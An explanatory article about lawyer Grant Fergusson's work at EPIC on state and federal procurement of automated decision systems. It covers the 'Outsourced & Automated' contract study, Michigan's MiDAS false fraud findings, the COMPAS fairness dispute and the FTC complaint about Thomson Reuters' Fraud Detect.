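# Grant Fergusson on state AI legislation and automated decision-making rules

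## Who is Grant Fergusson, and what kind of AI does he write about?

Grant Fergusson is an American lawyer who has written about the software that US state agencies use to make decisions about people, such as who gets unemployment benefits and whom to investigate for fraud. He did this work at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C. His main publication, *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), is a study of procurement, or how government agencies buy goods and services, and of the private companies that sell automated systems to the states. His other main work is a 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, about a Thomson Reuters fraud-detection product.

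Fergusson joined EPIC as an Equal Justice Works Fellow. Equal Justice Works is a US non-profit that funds early-career lawyers to work at public-interest organisations. He was still a fellow in October 2023, when he summarised the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and was working on AI and automated decision-making in state and local government. He later became counsel at EPIC but has since left, and its staff list no longer included him by June 2026. Calli Schroeder directs EPIC's AI & Human Rights Program. Kabbas Azhar, who contributed to the 2023 study as a law clerk, is an Equal Justice Works Fellow at EPIC.

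### How EPIC works

EPIC, founded in 1994, describes its purpose as securing "the fundamental right to privacy in the digital age for all people". Besides bringing lawsuits, it mostly obtains documents from governments and presents arguments to officials who, unlike EPIC, can make or enforce rules.

The documents come from requests under state open-records laws, which, like the federal Freedom of Information Act, let outsiders ask an agency for its records. For the 2023 study, EPIC asked for contracts, as well as validation studies, data-sharing agreements, privacy assessments and internal policies that would show how each system worked after the purchase. Fergusson lists 47 state and local agencies that received requests, 21 of which provided no records that matched the request. Illinois withheld several documents about an unemployment fraud detector as "proprietary and confidential".

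A complaint, such as the Thomson Reuters filing, is a request that an enforcement agency investigate a company or practice. The agency may decline. According to its *Government Use of AI*, EPIC also urged the Department of Justice in 2023 to investigate whether gunshot detectors, which listen for shots and alert the police, have discriminatory effects.

In December 2023 EPIC (2023) sent about 35 pages of comments on a draft memorandum about federal agencies' use of AI to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets policy for those agencies. EPIC has continued this work without Fergusson. In August 2026 EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to drop "unbiased AI" requirements from its draft contract terms for large language models. The agency had already removed one provision after the groups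 commented on an earlier draft. That is encouraging for EPIC, though the comments may not have caused the change.

EPIC's staff also testify before legislatures and regulators, and their testimony introduces many of the terms used in state AI bills. In February 2025 Kara Williams, then a law fellow at EPIC, spoke for a Connecticut bill on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful different treatment or impact based on a trait such as race or disability. A week later, as EPIC (2025) reported, Williams supported a Maryland bill on "consequential decisions", which significantly affect a person's access to things like work, housing or health care. The bill put duties on developers, the companies that build AI systems, and on deployers, the businesses or agencies that use them to make decisions. EPIC also wanted it to include a private right of action,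 so that a harmed person could sue instead of waiting for officials to act. Davisson (2025) bluntly told California's privacy regulator that its board "is dropping the ball today" on its proposed rules for automated decisions.

EPIC publishes much of its work in its own name, so it is easy to credit Fergusson with too much. EPIC lists him as the only author of its 2023 study, *Outsourced & Automated*, with nine colleagues as contributors, but the research behind it was a group effort. In 2021, a team of EPIC lawyers began looking into which agencies in the District of Columbia used AI, and in November 2022 they published their findings as *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*. *Outsourced & Automated* extended that search to the states. Ben Winters, one of the nine contributors, says he led EPIC's AI and human rights work before he left. He now directs AI and privacy at the Consumer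 Federation of America. Williams and John Davisson gave the testimony in Connecticut, Maryland and California.

Other documents draw on Fergusson's work but are not his own. In 2024 EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, led a coalition's comments on federal AI purchasing, which cite *Outsourced & Automated* under his name. The citation is evidence that colleagues used the study, but not that he drafted the comments. The scorecard for rating AI bills that StateScoop covered in June 2024 is likewise primarily an EPIC publication.

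### Four uses and three kinds of machinery

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or strongly shape a decision about a person. Fergusson groups its common government uses under four headings.

Risk scoring estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as drop out of school or commit another crime. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants on about two dozen factors, including "social isolation" and "substance abuse". The score usually goes to a person, who makes the final decision. Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin sentence that relied partly on COMPAS. The state's supreme court accepted that the score came from data about groups and not about him, but ruled against him in 2016 because the sentencing court had also considered other factors.

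Eligibility screening compares an applicant's details, or details from government and commercial databases, with the criteria for a service. In Arkansas in 2019, three disabled people lost some or all of their home care under a new automated assessment, although their health had not improved.

Fraud-detection software compares what an applicant has reported with other databases to find inconsistencies, and often ranks cases for investigators. The company that sold FraudCaster to the District of Columbia promised that it would be a "force multiplier" for the agency's staff. Thomson Reuters owns that company, and the product, now called Fraud Detect, is the one in the 2024 complaint. A flag determines who has to answer questions, even if it doesn't stop anyone's payments.

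The fourth heading, predictive policing, covers more than prediction. Fergusson includes maps of where crime occurs, which can serve as forecasts, but also automated surveillance of public spaces, much of which predicts nothing. A gunshot detector, for instance, detects sounds that have already happened, and it can misidentify other noises as shots.

These headings describe purposes, and one product can serve several of them. Fergusson separately distinguishes three levels of complexity in how the software reaches its result.

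In the simplest systems, a programmer writes fixed rules and the computer applies them. If a benefit has an income limit, the program compares the applicant's income with it. Anyone who can see the rule can check it against the law, and a mistake in the rule will affect every applicant in the same position.

Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from large numbers of past cases. If cases with a certain pattern of addresses and earnings were often labelled as fraud, the software can associate that pattern with fraud without anyone writing the rule. These rules are generalisations, so they can be wrong about anyone unusual. They can also repeat past discrimination. Even if an agency removes race from the data, a ZIP code or surname may serve as a proxy for it.

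Generative AI produces text or other content, and agencies use it for things like support chatbots and letters to applicants. It can produce fluent but false statements, which is a serious problem if a claimant relies on a chatbot for a deadline. Fergusson wrote in 2023, when these tools had only recently begun to appear in state purchasing agreements, and he says less about them than about older kinds of AI.

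### One claim for unemployment benefits

Fergusson says that, as of 2023, applications for unemployment insurance in Ohio and eight other states first went through uFACTS, a system from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The applicant gives the state the details required on the form, and uFACTS connects them with Deloitte's own database without the applicant's express consent. The system can verify identity and look for signs of fraud, and it assesses eligibility using Deloitte's source code and data tables. Fergusson writes that in some cases the system may reject the claim without any human review. He doesn't estimate how often that happens, though the frequency would matter a lot.

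A rejected applicant can dispute the result, but needs to know whether the error was a mistyped date, an old database record, or a rule that misstates the law. The company may treat the program's logic as a trade secret, so even the agency's staff may be unable to say. Contractors' access to these systems is another weak point. In 2021 an employee of one of Deloitte's subcontractors got into Ohio's system and removed fraud flags for money. She could still open individual applications after she lost her job.

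Michigan's earlier system, MiDAS, shows what can happen to an honest applicant on the same path. The state's unemployment agency paid the company Fast Enterprises $47 million in 2013 to build and run it. If an applicant left a field blank, MiDAS flagged the application for fraud. It also used applicants' entire income where it should have used individual paychecks, which produced more flags. People who tried to dispute a finding received a questionnaire with answers already filled in, and those answers flagged them again. Fergusson puts the number of false accusations at over 40,000. The agency stopped relying on the automated findings about three years later, as part of a legal settlement, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $78 million to move to uFACTS.

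### What counts as an "AI system"

As Fergusson describes them, none of those faults required machine learning. The software followed a bad fixed rule under which a blank field triggered an accusation. Defining "AI" as only software that learns would exclude one of the largest failures of automated government he describes.

Fergusson's definition of AI covers MiDAS. *Outsourced & Automated* defines an "AI system" as any system that automates a process, aids human decision-making or replaces it, including simple rule-based software. He explains briefly that he defines the term by what the software does because experts disagree about it. Some confine it to fully autonomous systems that make complex decisions, while others include algorithms that work like flowcharts. MiDAS is a stronger reason for this approach than the disagreement among experts. An applicant falsely accused of fraud is no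 better off because the program was simple. A narrow definition would also make it easy for agencies and vendors to avoid any rule that used it, since they could describe their product as ordinary software.

The words "automates a process" are a problem because, read literally, they cover a payroll program or a scheduled email. Fergusson's list of state contracts shows the effect. Its ten entries for Alabama include software that extracts information from documents and a LexisNexis service that matches and validates data in batches. Either might feed into a decision about someone's benefits (fraud detection, for example, relies on data matching), but the list doesn't establish that Alabama used them that way. The most expensive entry, for Aisera's chatbots and assistants, accounts for about $2.4 million of the roughly $2.6 million in estimated costs for the state. These are AI by anyone's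 definition, but a chatbot that answers questions doesn't necessarily decide anything about the person who asks.

Fergusson could have used a narrower definition. He introduces his four uses as functions that "impact decisions about people", and a test based on that phrase would still include MiDAS and COMPAS. It would exclude document extraction unless the output went into such a decision. But this test would have taken much more work to apply, because a contract records what an agency bought and often contains little information about how the agency used it. The broad definition was probably more practical for searching contracts in all fifty states.

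The study's definition affects how to read its headline number. EPIC's page for the study refers to 621 state contracts "for AI or automated decision-making systems", which is a fair description. Fergusson's own summary shortens this to 621 "AI contracts", and the study's subtitle is *How AI Companies Have Taken Over Government Decision-Making*. Together, these could easily lead a reader to conclude that EPIC had found 621 cases of automated decisions about people. Fergusson also warns that the study "only scrapes the surface", since there are certainly contracts that EPIC didn't find. As a measure of automated decisions about people, the count is therefore too high because of the definition and too low because the search was incomplete. Nothing in the study indicates which error is larger.

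## What did his study of state AI contracts find?

In *Outsourced & Automated*, which EPIC published in September 2023, Fergusson estimates that the 621 state contracts are worth $720 million, with ten companies accounting for over $715 million of that. He argues that states buy AI systems through the same process as printers and elevators, even though an AI system can take over decisions that the law entrusts to the agency. His cases support this argument fairly well, but his figures are weaker because they depend on a generous assumption about what states bought and on a contract table that contains errors.

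When an agency changes its policy in the usual way, it often has to consult the public and give reasons. A programmer's choice about how to calculate someone's income can have the same effect as a new policy, but the agency acquires it as part of a product. Fergusson quotes the scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who write that such purchases involve "no public participation, no reasoned deliberation, and no factual record".

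### How EPIC looked for contracts

EPIC's team chose its targets from news stories, court filings and contracting databases that already pointed to AI, mainly in criminal justice, employment, health, housing and welfare. It sent records requests to agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia, usually naming a particular system or company. Twenty-one agencies sent nothing relevant, including Michigan's unemployment agency, which ran MiDAS, though the study does include Michigan contracts under the state's technology department. The team also searched contracting databases in all fifty states, interviewed agency employees and corresponded with legal aid organisations.

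This is a sensible way to find AI contracts, but the results are a poor basis for comparing states. The table has nine entries for Wyoming and only one for New York, a LexisNexis contract worth $553,314, but that doesn't show that Wyoming's government uses more AI.

### Three ways to buy an AI system

Under competitive bidding, an agency publishes a request for proposals, companies submit bids, and the agency picks one using criteria such as cost and effectiveness, then negotiates the final terms. Fergusson considers this the most transparent route, and says EPIC found its contracts in large part through the public databases that go with it. He objects that it favours big companies, which can afford to write elaborate bids. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have a further advantage because they have more data for training their systems.

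State laws also let agencies skip bidding, typically for routine services, cheap purchases and emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies facing a surge in claims used these exemptions to buy software quickly, which left little time to check it. Fergusson writes that Deloitte made over $410 million this way from at least eight states.

That number comes from a 2022 Forbes article, and his own table doesn't confirm it. Deloitte's entries add up to about $193 million, and none is labeled as a pandemic exemption. The table lists Illinois's $33.8 million contract for uFACTS as competitively bid, although elsewhere he cites what appears to be the same contract as an example of an exemption. The only entry with the pandemic label is a Thomson Reuters contract for $854,329. Forbes may well be right, since the table is incomplete.

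The third route is cooperative purchasing. One "lead state" negotiates a master agreement, and agencies in other states can buy under it without running their own bidding. The National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO) arranges many of these agreements, and Utah is the lead state for most of the entries in the table. Often a reseller such as Carahsoft or SHI International signs the master agreement instead of the AI company, and offers the AI product alongside many others. Someone searching a state's contracts for "Thomson Reuters" could therefore easily miss it.

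Fergusson objects that a state buying this way accepts terms another state negotiated, without examining how the system will work in its own programmes. The worry is reasonable, but he overstates it when he says the systems arrive without a competitive bid process. By his own account, the lead state still runs a procurement, and the other states don't run their own.

A bigger problem for Fergusson's preference for competitive bidding is that, according to his table, Michigan bought MiDAS and Wisconsin bought COMPAS that way, and both are among his main examples of harm. Bidding may have produced better public records, but it didn't prevent either system's problems. He recommends combining bidding with protective contract language, and his evidence supports the contract language much more strongly.

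### Where the $720 million comes from

The study's appendix says that state agencies "paid" vendors an estimated $720,009,232.96. EPIC's web page for the project calls the sum a "total possible market reach", which is more accurate. Many master agreements list prices but don't record what any state ordered, so EPIC assumed that every participating state had used every listed service at least once.

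Aisera's chatbots and assistants show how much this can matter. The company's full range comes to $2,372,080 per state, and Fergusson says that 40 states could buy it:

$2,372,080 × 40 = $94,883,200

About $95 million of the total is possible spending on products from one company, Aisera. The study doesn't show that any state bought the full range, and some of the 40 states may have bought nothing. Yet this figure is apparently why Aisera ranks fourth among the vendors Fergusson calls most profitable, just ahead of Fast Enterprises, whose $88.9 million comes from a specific contract with Michigan.

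The table also doesn't match the totals. It has 578 entries, not 621, and their costs add up to about $752 million. It includes Accenture's $121.3 million contract with Arizona twice and lists Aisera under only four states. Removing the duplicate and adding the other 36 states for Aisera gives about $716 million, close to the published figure. EPIC probably calculated its total from a better version of the table than the one it printed.

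On that reconstruction, around $140 million, or a fifth of the total, comes from multiplying price lists across states. The rest comes mostly from a few large contracts with particular states. These are the nine largest:

| Vendor | State | Purpose | Estimated cost | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Arizona | Public benefits | $121.3 million | Competitive bid |
| Optum | North Carolina | Medicaid management | $109.5 million | Cooperative |
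| Fast Enterprises | Michigan | Unemployment (MiDAS) | $88.9 million | Competitive bid |
| Deloitte | Michigan | Unemployment (uFACTS) | $59.6 million | Competitive bid |
| Optum | Montana | Medicaid management | $40.2 million | Cooperative |
| Deloitte | Virginia | Risk analytics | $40.0 million | Competitive bid |
| Deloitte | Ohio | Pandemic unemployment | $37.3 million | Unclear |
| Deloitte | Illinois | Unemployment (uFACTS) | $33.8 million | Competitive bid |
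| IBM | South Carolina | Medicaid applications | $22.7 million | Competitive bid |

Together they come to about $553 million, more than three quarters of the published total. These are contract values, so they don't show what each state eventually paid either, but each one refers to a real purchase.

In his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Fergusson writes that states signed most of the contracts without a competitive process. This is true by count, since about 550 of the 578 entries are cooperative, but not by value, because the six competitively bid contracts above alone account for half of the $720 million. He also says that officials in at least 42 states agreed to cooperative purchases that would send over $184 million to dozens of AI vendors, but Optum's contracts with two states make up nearly $150 million of the cooperative spending in the table.

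The claim that a handful of companies dominate still holds, because Accenture, Deloitte, Optum and Fast Enterprises would lead the list even without the price-list assumption.

### Michigan after MiDAS

MiDAS, which falsely accused over 40,000 people of fraud, is the strongest case in the study. Fergusson gives its price as $47 million in the text but $88.9 million in the table. The difference may come from later amendments, which he says agencies often use to extend contracts and raise their price.

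Fergusson writes that Michigan replaced MiDAS with Deloitte's uFACTS in 2022, but the state only selected Deloitte that year, and the change took much longer. The unemployment agency launched a new system called MiUI on 9 November 2026, replacing a 14-year-old web portal, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The article doesn't mention Deloitte or MiDAS, but MiUI is probably the system Michigan ordered from Deloitte.

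State officials describe the change as part of a plan to automate standard procedures so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Workers must now confirm every week, instead of every two weeks, that they still qualify, and some may receive notices that they did so late. The agency expects to find that most of them weren't late or had a good reason, and it has promised to review each situation individually, Daily Press reports. If it does, that will be an improvement on MiDAS, whose dispute questionnaire came with incriminating answers already filled in. MiUI has been running for less than a month, so it's too early to know how often it makes mistakes.

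Changing vendors doesn't guarantee different results. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes errors in the systems that Deloitte runs for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2025 Michigan denied coverage to Marie Noon, who was eligible, because of an error in its benefits system. Even though Noon is a former bank manager who calls herself "tech-savvy", she needed months to get the decision reversed.

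### COMPAS and the argument over fairness

As evidence of bias, Fergusson cites a 2016 investigation of COMPAS in Florida by the news organisation ProPublica. Only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. He adds that black defendants received high risk scores almost twice as often as white defendants.

ProPublica found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, replied that this was the wrong way to measure fairness. It considered a score fair if black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at about the same rate, and said that COMPAS passed this test.

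Both could be right about the numbers. In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B do. A tool flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. By Northpointe's measure, the tool treats the groups equally. But it has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in group A who didn't reoffend (40%), and 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise the accuracy of its flags, the rate of wrongful flags and the rate of missed reoffenders all at once.

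Fergusson doesn't discuss this dispute, and he goes too far when he writes that COMPAS flagged people "based on their race", since a gap in error rates doesn't show what caused it. He does point out that criminal records reflect how police have treated different groups, which is a problem for Northpointe's measure as well as ProPublica's. The dispute also matters for his proposed audits, because an auditor would have to choose a measure, and COMPAS could pass under one and fail under the other.

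His point about secrecy is stronger. Eric Loomis, who lost his challenge to COMPAS in Wisconsin, had argued that the score violated his constitutional right to an individualised sentence based on accurate information. He asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case in 2017, and it declined. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in that court, had opposed the request and wrote that "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Fergusson says Wisconsin didn't know either. Loomis was complaining about gender bias, so the lack of information about the software counted against him, even though he had the least access to it.

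### How a contract clause can fail

The most practical part of the study compares clauses from real contracts. One of them, in the master agreement that covers Aisera, bars the contractor from an agency's data except for purposes such as running its data centres or fixing a technical problem. But the clause may not protect new data that an AI system produces, such as an inference from someone's records that they are likely to commit fraud, because the agency never supplied it. Fergusson prefers Illinois's contract with Thomson Reuters, which gives the state "sole and exclusive ownership" of the work and data that the vendor creates. This appears to cover inferences, and so would stop the vendor from reusing them without the state's agreement, though it wouldn't make them more accurate.

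Michigan's contract for MiDAS gave the state the right to audit Fast Enterprises' data privacy and security programme, on site and at the state's expense. But a company can keep people's data secure and still miscalculate their incomes, so even a thorough audit could have missed the false fraud findings.

The later contract with Deloitte is better because it requires the company to deposit the software's source code and documentation with a third-party escrow agent. At the state's request and expense, the agent can check that the deposit is complete and compare it with the software. With access to the code, an auditor could spot a rule that treats a blank field as fraud. Fergusson offers this clause as one path to better audits, but it's only a partial fix, because the passage he quotes doesn't require anyone to test the software on sample claims or correct the errors found.

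He also wants every contract to state a maximum price. RentGrow, which screens tenants for the District of Columbia's housing authority, charges by the search, so the public can't easily see the total. Iowa's contract for fraud detection caps only the first stage of work, at $45,000, while his table puts the whole contract at $89,780.

### The four reforms

Fergusson's first proposal is independent audits, with bans on systems that an audit couldn't make safe. Companies would describe a system's abilities and limits when they bid, so officials could compare them with the intended job. During the contract, auditors would examine the training data, test the system under difficult conditions and check whether its accuracy declined over time. Agencies would publish the results, and someone would need the power to act on them. Fergusson would ban emotion recognition, because he says there is no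 evidence that it is reliable, and one-to-many biometric surveillance, which compares a person's face or other physical traits with a database of many people.

Second, he wants states to require protective contract terms by law or regulation, so that agencies don't have to negotiate for them with more knowledgeable companies. The terms would restrict what vendors do with data, require them to explain how their systems work, and either end the contract on a set date or transfer control to the agency. Trained staff would also have to review decisions. Human review might have spared many people in Michigan, but it only works if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. He notes that judges often side with AI systems because their outputs seem more objective than caseworkers' evidence.

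Under the third reform, agencies would tell people when software had affected their case, let them appeal or opt out, and keep a public database of audits and other documents. *Elder v. Gillespie*, the lawsuit over the Arkansas home-care cuts, shows why he starts with information. Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor argued that the state had cut their care without adequate written notice and a hearing. They didn't directly argue that the automated assessment was wrong, partly because they had trouble finding out how it worked. They won in court and received a $500,000 settlement. That was a good result for the three of them, but a state could comply by sending clearer letters without changing the assessment.

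For especially important decisions, he suggests that agencies explore "third-party beneficiary rights". Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a claimant usually can't sue a state's software supplier just for breaking a promise to the state. A third-party beneficiary clause gives the claimant that power. If the company had promised that a trained person would review every fraud finding, and it skipped the review, someone it had wrongly accused could seek a remedy. Unlike a new statutory right to sue, such a clause needs no legislation.

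The weakness is that the claimant can enforce only what the contract contains. The MiDAS audit clause would not have helped someone falsely accused of fraud, because it concerned data security. The agency would also have to persuade the vendor to accept the risk of lawsuits from thousands of people outside the contract, and the vendor would probably charge for it.

Finally, Fergusson says that an agency should return to human decision-making when it can't manage a system's risks. He gives Oregon as an example of an alternative, since it has used its own digital systems to administer long-term care since 1995. This is a good argument for keeping expertise inside government but an odd one for avoiding AI, because Oregon's software may well be an AI system under his broad definition.

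### Can states afford it?

Most of these reforms require money and skilled staff, but Fergusson says that agencies lack the funding and training to oversee AI, and he gives that shortage as one reason they buy it. An agency that can't hire enough caseworkers will struggle to go back to human decisions, and one without technical staff may not understand an audit it has paid for.

He replies that bad systems are expensive too, and that many have cost states millions more in litigation than they saved. Michigan's experience makes this plausible, but he doesn't compare savings with legal costs across the systems in his study, so he hasn't shown that it is true of many. He also doesn't estimate what his audits would cost. Vendors object that publishing how a fraud detector works would help fraudsters avoid it. Giving an independent auditor confidential access would address much of that concern,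 but it wouldn't help a claimant who needs to know why the software flagged them.

The cost objection is much weaker for large systems. Wooten (2026), in *New York replacing decades-old unemployment system; temporary shutdown will delay payments*, puts the price of that state's new system at $188 million, about a quarter of Fergusson's total for the whole country. One percent of the New York price would provide almost $1.9 million for testing. But for a contract like Iowa's, with its $45,000 first stage, a serious audit could cost more than the software. Cooperative purchasing might help here, since a lead state could commission one audit and share it with every state that uses the agreement. Each state would still have to test the system on its own data and rules, as Fergusson recommends, but it could build on the shared audit.

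## What did he ask federal law and federal agencies to do?

Fergusson's proposals for contracts only work if states adopt them, but in their federal work, he and his EPIC colleagues mostly asked agencies to use powers they already had. This is quicker than passing a law, but the agency can decline. Their most ambitious attempt was the complaint they filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2024 about Thomson Reuters' Fraud Detect. They also commented on White House rules for federal agencies' own use of AI and wrote two reports on generative AI.

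### How Fraud Detect works

Davisson, Winters and Fergusson jointly signed EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). Fergusson was the most junior of the three.

Thomson Reuters bought Pondera Solutions, the developer of Fraud Detect, in March 2020. It connected the software, then called FraudCaster, to CLEAR, its searchable database of billions of records from over 60 sources. Fraud Detect combines an agency's benefits records with commercial data such as addresses, criminal records, known associates and social media profiles. It issues alerts about people whose behaviour looks unusual, uses the number and severity of those alerts to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and ranks households for investigators.

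Some alerts make obvious sense, such as one for benefits going to a dead person, but others are much weaker evidence. As of January 2021, people could trigger an alert by travelling 25 miles or more to a big-box store, or by checking the balance on their benefits card 12 or more times in a year. Someone who checks once a month would meet that threshold. EPIC's background page on Pondera also lists an alert for two or more households that use the same IP address, which could easily happen in a shelter or a public library. A good system might give these signs very little weight, but outsiders can't check whether Pondera's does.

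StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint* reports that 42 states use the Thomson Reuters system. That number comes from Fergusson's study of contracts, many of which only gave agencies the option to buy. EPIC (2024) more carefully wrote in its announcement that Thomson Reuters "has offered" the system in at least 42 states. The complaint names Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Nevada and the District of Columbia as places where the company runs it for benefits agencies.

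### How often was it wrong?

The best evidence comes from California, which hired Pondera in December 2020 to review 10 million unemployment claims it had already paid. Pondera flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the state suspended benefits for all of them. More than 600,000 of the flagged claims, or 54%, turned out to be legitimate. EPIC takes these figures from a 2022 report by California's Legislative Analyst's Office and the Sacramento Bee's coverage of it.

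EPIC calls this a 46% "accuracy rate", which is misleading. At most 46% of the flags were correct, since EPIC doesn't establish that the other 500,000 or so flagged claims were all fraudulent. Accuracy would normally cover all 10 million claims. The 600,000 known false flags are 6% of that total, so Pondera classified 94% of claims correctly if it made no other mistakes, but nobody knows how much fraud it missed. The 54% of flags known to be false matters more to claimants, because California stopped paying everyone who was flagged.

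California made the decision to suspend the claims, which is probably the main weakness in the case against the company. Pondera's design document for the District of Columbia describes alerts as conditions that "warrant further review". If California had reviewed the claims before suspending them, many of those 600,000 people might have kept their benefits.

The Iowa evidence is weaker. Andrew Dorliae lost his job at Whirlpool in 2018 and applied for unemployment benefits. The state approved him, then reversed its decision after his employer objected, and used FraudCaster to start recovering the money. He was flagged for fraud and threatened with debt collection, and regained his eligibility only after repeated appeals. But the first mistake was the agency's reversal, and all of this happened before Thomson Reuters owned Pondera. Iowa is a better example of a different problem, a state buying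 a fraud detector and using it to collect debts. According to EPIC, Pondera's contract treated an improper payment as fraud even with no other sign of fraud.

The District of Columbia's human services department told EPIC that it had no documents about accuracy testing. The department was relying on the product without having any test results, though the company may have tested it.

### The legal argument

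EPIC's main claim is under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. EPIC points to lost benefits and wrongful demands for repayment.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury. Claimants often don't know that Fraud Detect exists, and can't opt out if they want benefits.
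- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. EPIC argues that people whom the system doesn't flag gain nothing from it, and that its cost probably cancels out any savings.

The first two arguments are strong, at least for California, but the third is not. EPIC bases the cost on Fergusson's estimate of $30,861,374 in contracts, which its complaint describes as both a minimum ("at least") and a maximum ("up to"). Either way, it is small next to pandemic fraud. StateScoop's *Nonprofit behind FTC complaint about automated fraud-detection software* puts thefts from relief programmes at hundreds of billions of dollars. Preventing a tenth of one percent of $100 billion in fraud would save $100 million, more than three times EPIC's figure. EPIC would have done better to argue that states could have caught the same fraud with fewer false accusations.

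Deception requires a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. EPIC alleges deception but develops the argument much less, perhaps because Thomson Reuters made its sales claims to agencies, not to claimants.

Because states made the final decisions, EPIC argues that a company also breaks the law when it gives others the "means and instrumentalities" for unfair or deceptive acts. On this theory, Thomson Reuters is responsible because it sold agencies a faulty system without the information they needed to check its results. The FTC has used this theory before, but here it would have to show that the missing information mattered, since California might have suspended all those claims even with that information.

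The complaint also invokes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile information about people for others to use in decisions about credit, jobs and some government benefits. If the Act covers Fraud Detect, Thomson Reuters must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", leave out most negative information more than seven years old, and generally investigate disputes within 30 days. It must also tell its customers about their duties under the Act and let them show a report to the person it harmed. EPIC found no dispute procedure in any of the Fraud Detect contracts it identified.

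Thomson Reuters tried to stay outside the Act. It said on its website that customers may not use Fraud Detect as a factor in establishing eligibility for government benefits, but on the same page it marketed the product for unemployment insurance and food assistance. This contradiction is EPIC's best evidence. The company could reply that an alert only starts an investigation and doesn't decide anyone's eligibility. It could also note that the Act refers to benefits for which the law requires an agency to consider an applicant's "financial responsibility or status". That fits food assistance, which has income limits, better than unemployment insurance, which depends mostly on past work and is the subject of all the California evidence.

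### What EPIC wanted, and what it could get

EPIC asked the FTC to investigate, stop any unlawful practices, and require accuracy testing and independent audits. Thomson Reuters would have to notify people harmed by wrong alerts and explain fraud findings in writing. It would also have to delete any data, models or algorithms it had built from unlawfully obtained data or used in unacceptably risky ways. EPIC didn't specifically request compensation, so people who had lost months of benefits might have received only a notice and a written explanation.

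Fergusson modelled these requests on the FTC's action against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The FTC had recently banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition because the company lacked reasonable safeguards, which shows that the agency was willing to penalise careless use of AI under existing law. The Fraud Detect case would be harder because Thomson Reuters sells to governments, whereas Rite Aid used facial recognition on its own customers.

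Fergusson told StateScoop that EPIC's investigation took three years, partly because the contracts were hard to read and contained little about how the algorithms worked. He said the companies had often written the contracts themselves. He objected to using data that "didn't make sense for fraud detection", such as how far people travel for groceries, and described EPIC's demands as "the bare minimum" that people expect of government.

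Neither of StateScoop's articles includes a response from Thomson Reuters. Jon Coss, who ran Pondera and became a Thomson Reuters vice president, had earlier defended secrecy with the common argument that openness helps fraudsters. EPIC notes that he had also said he believed 75% of applications to federal programmes in some states were "very likely fraud". Pondera's own review in California flagged 11% of claims, and most of those flags were wrong.

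The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential until it sues or settles, and political changes can weaken a complaint in the meantime. EPIC cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as one of the "established public policies" the FTC could consider in deciding what was unfair, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The statutes EPIC relied on don't depend on the order, but the FTC's interest in applying them to AI vendors can change with its leadership.

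In August 2026, EPIC joined about two dozen groups in an open letter to Thomson Reuters. The letter, EPIC's *End the Sale of Commercial Surveillance Products Circumventing Fourth Amendment Protections* (2026), asks the company to stop selling government agencies access to CLEAR. It is about warrantless surveillance and doesn't mention Fraud Detect. The signatories acknowledge that "loopholes in current law" may permit the sales, so they appeal to the company's values rather than to a regulator.

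### Rules for the federal government's own AI

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft memorandum that would require agencies to take minimum precautions with AI that affects people's rights or safety. Fergusson signed EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) along with Davisson, Winters and Jake Wiener.

EPIC supported the draft but expected agencies to look for ways around it, since the strict rules applied only to systems that an agency classified as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". For example, an agency might leave software that writes letters to benefits applicants out of both categories because it doesn't decide who is eligible, but a late or incorrect letter can cause someone to miss an appeal. EPIC therefore wanted a basic assessment of every AI system, with the stricter rules added for riskier ones.

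It also asked OMB to prohibit some uses or presume that they broke the rules, including social scoring, emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition. Fergusson had already wanted states to ban the last two. It also wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. EPIC had good reason to want this. Federal law has required agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information technology since 2002, but EPIC had found that the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service failed to do required assessments.

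EPIC's purchasing requests came largely from *Outsourced & Automated*. EPIC offered the study's Illinois ownership clause and Michigan escrow clause as starting points for standard contract language, but didn't want OMB to copy either unchanged. It also repeated Fergusson's call for contracts with an end date or a handover to the agency, though it said it hadn't found an example of such a contract.

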